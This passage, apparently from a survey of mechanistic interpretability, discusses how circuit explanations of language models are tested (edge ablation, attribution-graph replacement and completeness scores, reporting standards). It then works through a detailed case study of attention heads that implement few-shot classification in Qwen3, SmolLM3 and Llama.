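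The search seems to pick one of many subsets of edges that work equally well. It found different circuits for rare and common tokens, but repeated searches on the same frequency band also produced different circuits. Edges found for only one band also helped on the others, and the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model except the smallest. The different edges therefore may not mean that the models copy rare and common tokens in different ways. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules that relied on different components, and the researchers' tests distinguished the two rules.

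The result depends on ablating edges individually. Many studies instead keep all outgoing edges of any component that has at least one selected edge. Doing so raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits. The study did not cover token positions or features inside a component, so separate mechanisms could still exist at those levels.

Two explanations that name different heads can both pass a faithfulness test and still be compatible accounts of the computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the circuit search and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs.

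A circuit's score can also vary widely between prompts that look like small variations of one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 on one kind of prompt and scored them on that kind and others. A circuit found on prompts with the correct name first scored −0.12 on those prompts and 0.20 on prompts with the correct name second. A circuit found on the second kind scored −0.25 on the first kind and 0.12 on the second. Both circuits are poor, but both did better when the correct name came second, as the hand-made circuit did for Miller and colleagues. An average over both orders would mostly depend on how many prompts of each kind it included.

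### Scores of attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues introduced two scores for attribution graphs. Besides token embeddings and features, a graph contains error nodes, which represent the parts of the MLP outputs that the transcoder does not reproduce. Both scores measure how much influence comes through features rather than error nodes.

To compute them, one takes the absolute values of all edges into a node and rescales them to sum to 1. Let $B_{t,v}$ be the total influence of node $v$ on the output $t$ along all paths, and $f_v$ the share of the input to $v$ that does not come from error nodes. Then

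$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e} B_{t,e}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}$$

where $e$ runs over the token embeddings and $v$ over the features and the output, with $B_{t,t}$ set to 1. The completeness score looks at one step at a time, while the replacement score requires a path free of errors all the way from the prompt. Suppose a graph is a chain of five steps, and at each one 10% of the input comes from an error node. Completeness is 0.90, but replacement is only 0.9⁵, or 0.59.

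Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, published scores in November 2026 for four ways of training a cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B-Base, averaged over 100 prompts:

| Training method | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
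| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Even with the best method, 38% of the influence on the output traces back to an error node, so a completeness of 0.902 does not mean that the graph explains 90% of the computation.

Both scores can be high even when the graph doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. The edges assume frozen attention, and no node stands for an attention score. The causes of an attention pattern are therefore missing from both the explained part and the total, so omitting them doesn't lower either score. The extreme case is a model with attention layers but no MLPs. Its graphs have no error nodes, so both scores are exactly 1 on every prompt, even though the graphs leave out how an induction head finds the right position to copy from, which is most of what the head does.

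The choice of prompts makes this worse. Zhuo and colleagues excluded prompts in which the correct next token had already appeared, to avoid trivial predictions. That rules out cases like "Mary" and "Aunt Sally", where the answer depends most on why a head attended to one name and not another.

Ablating everything outside a circuit is a better test in this respect, as long as the heads recompute their attention patterns. For example, if someone leaves the S-inhibition heads out of the indirect-object circuit, the name movers attend more to "John" and the score falls. The test can still miss causes that the replacement values preserve, such as anything that is the same in all the prompts used to compute an average.

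Graph scores also cannot detect a transcoder that gets the right output through the wrong steps. The toy cross-layer transcoder that skipped a step would score 1 on both measures, because its graph would have no error nodes. To check the steps, Ameisen and colleagues change a feature in the original model and see whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. They report that the responses generally agreed with their graphs, with some deviations.

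### What a report should state

The figure of 87% means little without the procedure behind it. Written out, the result is that the average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10 when Wang and colleagues replaced the heads outside the circuit, position by position, with their averages over three-name prompts of the same template, and left all the MLPs intact. A reader can see from that sentence what the circuit had to do and what it got for free. Any report of a circuit should include the following:

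- The metric should come with its formula, the order of averaging and the spread over single prompts. If the claim is about one output, the report should give the score on that prompt.
- The replacement value should come with the prompts that supplied it, because whatever those prompts share with the originals is not part of the test.
- The granularity should include whether the test ablated components or edges, and which parts of the model it never touched. Positions matter too. According to *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), existing search methods treated a component as equally relevant at every position. A circuit found that way cannot support a claim that a head read from one particular word.
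- A baseline should show how random circuits of the same size score under the same test. For a claim of completeness, the report should also say how the researchers searched for $K$ and give the largest incompleteness they found.
- Held-out prompts should include new wordings and orders as well as new names, with a separate score for each kind.

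## A full check on one circuit: few-shot classification in three models

Gao and Gao tested one behaviour closely enough to check an attention explanation of it at all five links. They studied how three base models (models without instruction training), Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, use examples in the prompt to classify a sentence. A typical prompt lists twelve short sentences, each followed by an arrow and a label. In one version, nonsense sentences whose words end in "om" are labelled "quil", and those whose words end in "ak" are labelled "zorp". The prompt ends with a new sentence and an arrow, and the model has to supply the label. The labels are arbitrary, so the model can't have learned the mapping in training.

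On these prompts, Qwen's margin between the right label and the other one averages 0.68 nats (natural-log units), so the right label is about twice as probable.

Some heads in the upper layers attend from the final arrow mainly to the labels of sentences in the same class as the new sentence. Gao and Gao call these heads readers. With two classes, the most selective readers put 0.6 to 0.8 of their attention on the matching labels. This pattern suggests that the model may answer "quil" because it attends to the "quil" labels of similar sentences.

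### What the label positions hold

A heatmap marks such a position as "quil", but by the upper layers it also holds the class of the sentence before it. Gao and Gao separated the two kinds of content with two altered prompts, one with the labels exchanged and one with the sentences exchanged. They patched either the keys or the values of eight readers in Qwen from the altered prompt into the normal run, a version of the split between routing and content in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*. The changes in the margin, in nats, were:

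| What the altered prompt exchanges | Whole prompt | Keys of eight readers | Values of eight readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| Sentences | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

The values therefore carry the label and the keys carry the class. The eight readers do pass on the labels they attend to, so the explanation is right about the content. But they account for only 30% of the effect of exchanging labels and 19% of the effect of exchanging sentences. Patching both keys and values at the label positions across layers 21 to 29 gave −2.35 for the exchanged sentences, or 82% of the full effect.

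Patching the labels' keys and values in every layer had exactly the same effect as exchanging the labels in the prompt, but this is not evidence for the circuit, because it would happen in any transformer, even one with random weights. Gao and Gao prove that if two prompts of equal length differ only at certain positions, copying the keys and values at those positions from one prompt into the other, in every layer, reproduces the first prompt's output. They credit a reviewer with the point.

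Heads in the middle layers write the class into the label positions. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) had already described models merging each example with its label token. When Gao and Gao added the class signal by hand in SmolLM3, spreading it over four layers worked better (+0.56 nats) than putting the same total into one (+0.37), which suggests that later layers build on what earlier ones write.

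This earlier step also limits what a model can learn from examples. For instance, Qwen never learned to sort words by whether they had an odd or even number of letters, and Gao and Gao could not read that class from its vectors with a linear method. When they wrote a class signal into the prompt, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. A plot of the readers' attention would not show that the missing step was in how the model represented the sentences.

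### Whether the readers change the answer

Ablating twenty readers together lowered Qwen's margin by 0.74 nats on new prompts, roughly the whole margin, while ablating twenty random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. Ablating the most important single reader lowered it by only 0.09. The answer therefore depends on the readers as a group, and no single reader explains it.

Gao and Gao say many heads are needed because no head in Qwen directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer's logit. They conclude that at least seven heads must contribute to a margin of 1.3. But the margin is 0.68, which four heads could reach, and 1.33 is the change when the new sentence switches class. In practice, 14 heads account for half of that change and 46 account for 80%.

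Limited output doesn't fully explain the numbers either, because amplifying a few readers didn't make up for losing the rest. Ablating seventeen of the twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.89 on prompts with rare words as labels. Multiplying the output of the other three by four reduced the drop only to 0.46, and multiplying it by eight made the drop larger. The seventeen heads probably supply information that the other three don't. Gao and Gao also predicted that ablating the seven heads in the last layers with the largest direct contributions would lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5. It fell by 0.16, with an interval that includes zero.

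A patch can also have a large effect because it carries over general context from another prompt. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found this in a head that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct needs for calculations with clock times. Restoring the head's normal activations over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it. Copying its state from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.21, but copying from a prompt that asked for the same operation produced a larger increase, 1.34, so the first increase is not evidence that the patch transferred addition. Gao and Gao ran a comparable control with activations from a prompt that had different sentences of the same classes, and the answer moved by at most 0.06 nats. The effects they measured therefore depend on the class.

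Another 24 heads in Qwen, which Gao and Gao call brakes, work against the most recent label. Ablating them raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads. The readers give later examples more weight, and the brakes offset this bias, so the order of the examples makes no difference on average, but on half of the prompts, changing the order moved the margin by more than a nat. In a prompt that Gao and Gao traced in detail, the strongest heads in layers 29 to 34, which they describe as brakes and copiers, attended to the first token and the matching labels. As with the negative name movers in GPT-2, the attention pattern alone doesn't show whether such a head supports the label.

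In Llama, no single head in layers 16 to 27 changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats, but ablating the 20 strongest readers together lowered it by 0.56, and ablating the 24 strongest brakes together raised it by 1.90. With six examples instead of twelve, the effect of Llama's readers was too small to detect (−0.06, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.21). The evidence that the readers affect the answer is therefore weaker for Llama than for Qwen.

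### Why the readers attend to matching labels

Part of the reason is the match itself. Replacing the new sentence with one of the other class lowered Qwen's margin by 1.33 nats. Patching the outputs of two heads, 22.10 and 23.26, produced 40% of that change (−0.53), while patching random pairs produced less than 0.05. When Gao and Gao held the queries in all layers from 24 to 35 at their normal values, the two heads' effect shrank from −0.53 to −0.04. The two heads therefore affect the answer almost entirely by changing where later heads attend. SmolLM3 and Llama also represent the new sentence's class at the final arrow, but the effect is spread over more heads.

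Even when an example matches the new sentence, the model reads the labels mainly when some label in the prompt has repeated. The tempting explanation leaves out this condition. Gao and Gao compared pairs of prompts with the same four example sentences. In one prompt, two labels appear twice each, and in the other, all four labels are different. Both contain examples that match the new sentence. Reader 29.11 put 0.21 of its attention on the first token when labels repeated and 0.91 when they did not.

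The repeat signal, which Gao and Gao call the gate, is a single direction in the residual stream at the final arrow. In three strong readers, adding it to a prompt without repeated labels lowered the first token's attention score by 1.75 to 3.65 nats relative to the matching label's. This multiplies the label's weight relative to the first token's by 6 to 38. Adding random directions changed the score difference by at most 0.2 nats. The signal also helped the readers distinguish matching from non-matching labels, but only by a factor of about 1.5.

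The first token is an attention sink here. Removing its value in the readers' layers lowered the margin by 0.33 nats when no label repeated and by 0.03 nats when one did. Replacing it with the value from another prompt lowered the margin by 1.50 nats, so the readers do pass on something when they attend to the first token.

Gao and Gao could trace only part of this mechanism:

- Sixteen duplicate-token heads in layers 1 to 9 detect repeated labels. Ablating them lowered the gate signal from 18 to about 0, but prompts without repeats have a value of −21, so about half of the difference comes from an unknown source. In another experiment, the same ablation lowered the signal only to 13.
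- Adding the signal raised the margin by 0.58 nats, or by 0.90 at double strength. Removing it from the queries of the twenty readers reduced these gains to 0.43 and 0.61, so a quarter to a third of the effect passed through those queries. A repeat of the experiment gave about half. Gao and Gao searched the MLPs and the queries of other heads for the rest and found no separate route.

The link from duplicate-token heads to the answer did not fully replicate. Ablating these heads moved the gate signal in the predicted direction in all three models, but it raised SmolLM3's margin by 0.90 nats and lowered Llama's by 0.39. Gao and Gao consider the effect on behaviour established only for Qwen, and suggest that in the other two models these heads also carry other information. The gate is also weaker in Llama, which still gave a label on 67% of prompts without repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen.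 Llama also has heads that score highly on a standard test for induction heads but keep the readers' attention on the sink, which is the opposite of what one would expect from Qwen.

Experiments on small transformers trained from scratch suggest why a gate might develop. No gate appeared when reading the labels was always useful. When Gao and Gao made the answer unpredictable on prompts without repeats, four of five runs learned the task, and all four developed a gate. Moving the signal changed the answer in both directions in only two of the four, so the signal is probably part of a larger mechanism.

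### Predicting the attention weights

An account of why heads attend somewhere should predict their attention on new prompts. Suppose a prompt has $N$ labels, of which $n$ match the new sentence. If a matching label's attention score is higher than a non-matching label's by $L$, the softmax gives the matching labels a total weight of

$$m = \frac{n e^{L}}{n e^{L} + (N-n) + S}$$

where $S$ stands for the sink and all other positions. Gao and Gao fitted these constants for each head on twelve-example prompts with two to six classes. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured weight for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. It also predicted attention fairly well when each class had only one example.

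The formula failed on prompts with eighteen examples. Gao and Gao had set a limit of 0.07 on the median error, but the median was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, and nearly all the errors were overestimates. The formula predicts more total attention to the matching labels when there are more of them, but reader 29.11 gave them a total of 0.18 when there were six and 0.19 when there were nine. Gao and Gao can't yet explain why this total stays fixed. Their account of the readers' attention therefore holds for prompts of one length, and using it on a much longer prompt would be risky.

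### What happens after the readers

The readers contribute little to the answer directly. On the twelve-example prompts in Qwen, all the attention heads in layers 21 to 29 together directly contributed 0.14 of the 0.68-nat margin, while the heads in layers 30 to 35 contributed 0.66 and the late MLPs −0.11. Many heads in the last layers are copiers, which use what the readers brought to the final arrow to raise the label's score.

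To trace the routes, Gao and Gao patched the outputs of twenty readers from a prompt with the classes flipped. They then held the inputs of the late attention heads at their normal values, and afterwards those of the late MLPs as well. The shares below are for rare words and for symbols such as "foo":

| | Qwen | SmolLM3 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole flip that passes through the readers | 60% / 57% | 105% / 117% | 45% / 54% |
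| Of this, read by late attention heads | 25% / 35% | 36% / 18% | none |
| Of this, read by late MLPs | 39% / 30% | 27% / 47% | none |
| Of this, straight to the output | 36% / 35% | 37% / 35% | all |

In Qwen and SmolLM3, then, later components do work that the explanation attributes to the readers. Llama's readers seem to affect the output without going through later components, since holding those components' inputs fixed did not reduce the readers' effect.

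Gao and Gao did not work out what the late MLPs compute. In this experiment the MLPs passed on much of the readers' effect, but on the nonsense-word prompts their direct contribution opposed the change of class by 0.25 nats. Holding the MLPs at their normal values also increased the effect of heads 22.10 and 23.26. The MLPs may strengthen some signals and weaken others.

### Labels that are words

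Gao and Gao also used sentences with natural classes, such as animals and food, and varied only the labels. With "animal" and "food" as labels, the model can use the examples, the meanings of the labels or both. To separate the two, they presented each prompt once with the natural labels and once with the labels exchanged:

$$R = \tfrac12\,(m_{\text{natural}} + m_{\text{exchanged}}), \qquad P = \tfrac12\,(m_{\text{natural}} - m_{\text{exchanged}})$$

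$R$ is the part of the margin that follows the examples, and $P$ is the part that follows the meanings. Qwen's margins were 5.40 and 0.35 nats, so $R$ is about 2.9 and $P$ about 2.5. Even if the readers' attention to "animal" explained all of $R$, almost half of the natural-label margin would remain unexplained.

Gao and Gao conclude that the meaning part does not run through the circuit. Removing the MLPs outside the circuit lowered the margin by 3.8 nats with natural labels and by 1.1 nats with symbols. MLPs are therefore a likely source of $P$, but some of the 3.8 nats may come from $R$, which the natural-label margin also contains.

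The natural labels also revealed many readers that the earlier searches had missed. In layers 16 to 27 of Qwen, ablating any one of 73 further heads lowered the margin by more than 0.03 nats. The strongest of them put 0.4 to 0.7 of their attention on the labels that matched the answer. These heads attended in the same way when the labels were symbols, but then hardly affected the answer. This is probably the study's clearest evidence against judging a head's importance by its attention pattern. As an explanation, Gao and Gao suggest that many heads can copy a common word to the output, while few can copy an arbitrary token.

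They had also predicted that at most ten more heads in layers 28 to 35 would matter, and that removing the rest would make no difference. They found 37 that mattered, and the remaining heads mostly suppressed the answer.

The balance between examples and meanings changes with model size. In Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, $R$ grew from 1.07 to 3.90 nats and $P$ from 1.10 to 2.85. The larger models therefore followed exchanged labels more often, though the smallest already had readers, brakes and a gate. The total effect of the brakes peaked at 4 billion parameters, although Gao and Gao had expected it to grow steadily with size. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, both $R$ and $P$ grew about 2.5 times, whereas they had expected only $P$ to rise.

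### When a circuit outperforms its model

To test whether the named heads were enough, Gao and Gao kept those heads and the late MLPs, and replaced the outputs of all other heads at the final arrow. When the replacements were averages from natural text, the margin on rare-word labels fell about as much with the circuit kept as with random heads kept. It fell from 1.13 nats to −0.79 with the circuit, −0.83 with a random set of the same size and −0.82 with no heads. Miller and colleagues had shown that the choice of replacement values can change a circuit's score, but here that choice determined whether the test measured anything. The natural-text averages were 2.5 times as far from the heads' usual outputs as averages from similar prompts were, and probably put the model in a state it never normally enters.

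The replacements that worked came from similar prompts with the same pair of labels. The margins, in nats, were:

| Heads of Qwen kept at the final arrow | Rare-word labels | Symbol labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| None | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| Random set of about 79 | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| 79 named heads | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 189 named heads | 2.40 | 1.44 |

Gao and Gao say the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin on both kinds of label, but the figures are 59% for rare words and 49% for symbols. An error in an early version had made the symbol result look much better. The replacements came from the same sentences with a different pair of labels, so they still contained the right mapping, and the circuit appeared to exceed the full model by 0.49 nats. With the correct replacements, it fell 0.28 nats short.

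The 189 heads, 110 of which came from the search with natural labels, are about a sixth of Qwen's 1,152 heads. They more than double the full model's margin, with a normalised faithfulness of about 2.3 on both kinds of label. Scores above 1 are not rare. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, 125 of 817 scores fell outside the range from 0 to 1, and the highest was 2.49. Some scores fall outside it because the full model is barely better than an empty circuit, which makes the denominator small. That isn't the cause here, since the denominators are 0.95 and 0.69 nats.

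The choice of heads is a more likely cause. The search in layers 16 to 27 added heads whose removal lowered the margin, so the heads it left out were, on balance, suppressing the answer. Removing these omitted heads in layers 20 to 27 raised the margin by 0.99 nats for rare words and 0.40 nats for symbols.

Gao and Gao call the circuit complete because the remaining heads in the readers' layers add nothing to the right answer. This is reasonable if the question is which heads support the answer, which is what the CPR score of Mueller and colleagues measures. But the 189 heads do badly at matching the full model, which is what CMD measures. Their margins differ from the full model's by 1.26 and 0.89 nats, compared with 0.47 and 0.28 for the 79 heads. Keeping no heads at all gives a closer match than keeping the 189, with differences of 0.95 and 0.69.

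*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses another sense of completeness, in which removing the circuit should do as much damage as removing everything. In Gao and Gao's test of this on the instruction-tuned Qwen model, removing the 189 heads lowered the margin by 1.00 nats for rare words and 0.61 for symbols. Removing every head lowered it by 1.00 and 0.60, so the circuit passes almost perfectly. But this test removes the whole circuit, which is only one of the subsets that a complete circuit has to pass under Wang and colleagues' definition. When nothing is removed, the circuit's margin exceeds the full model's by 1.29 and 0.43 nats, so the circuit is incomplete by that definition. Gao and Gao do not report a search over other subsets.

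The final sets of heads in the other models, 122 in SmolLM3 and 163 in Llama, also exceeded the full model on rare-word labels, by 1.01 and 0.75 nats. On symbols, Llama's final set came within 0.03 nats of the full model, the only close match among the final sets on these prompts.

All these tests replaced heads only at the final arrow. Everything at the earlier positions ran normally, including the heads that write the class of each sentence into its label. The 189 heads are therefore enough to read the right label from a prompt that the rest of the model has already processed. The circuit would also have to include the heads that reduce the margin to explain why Qwen gives that label a margin of only 0.68 nats on the nonsense-word prompts.
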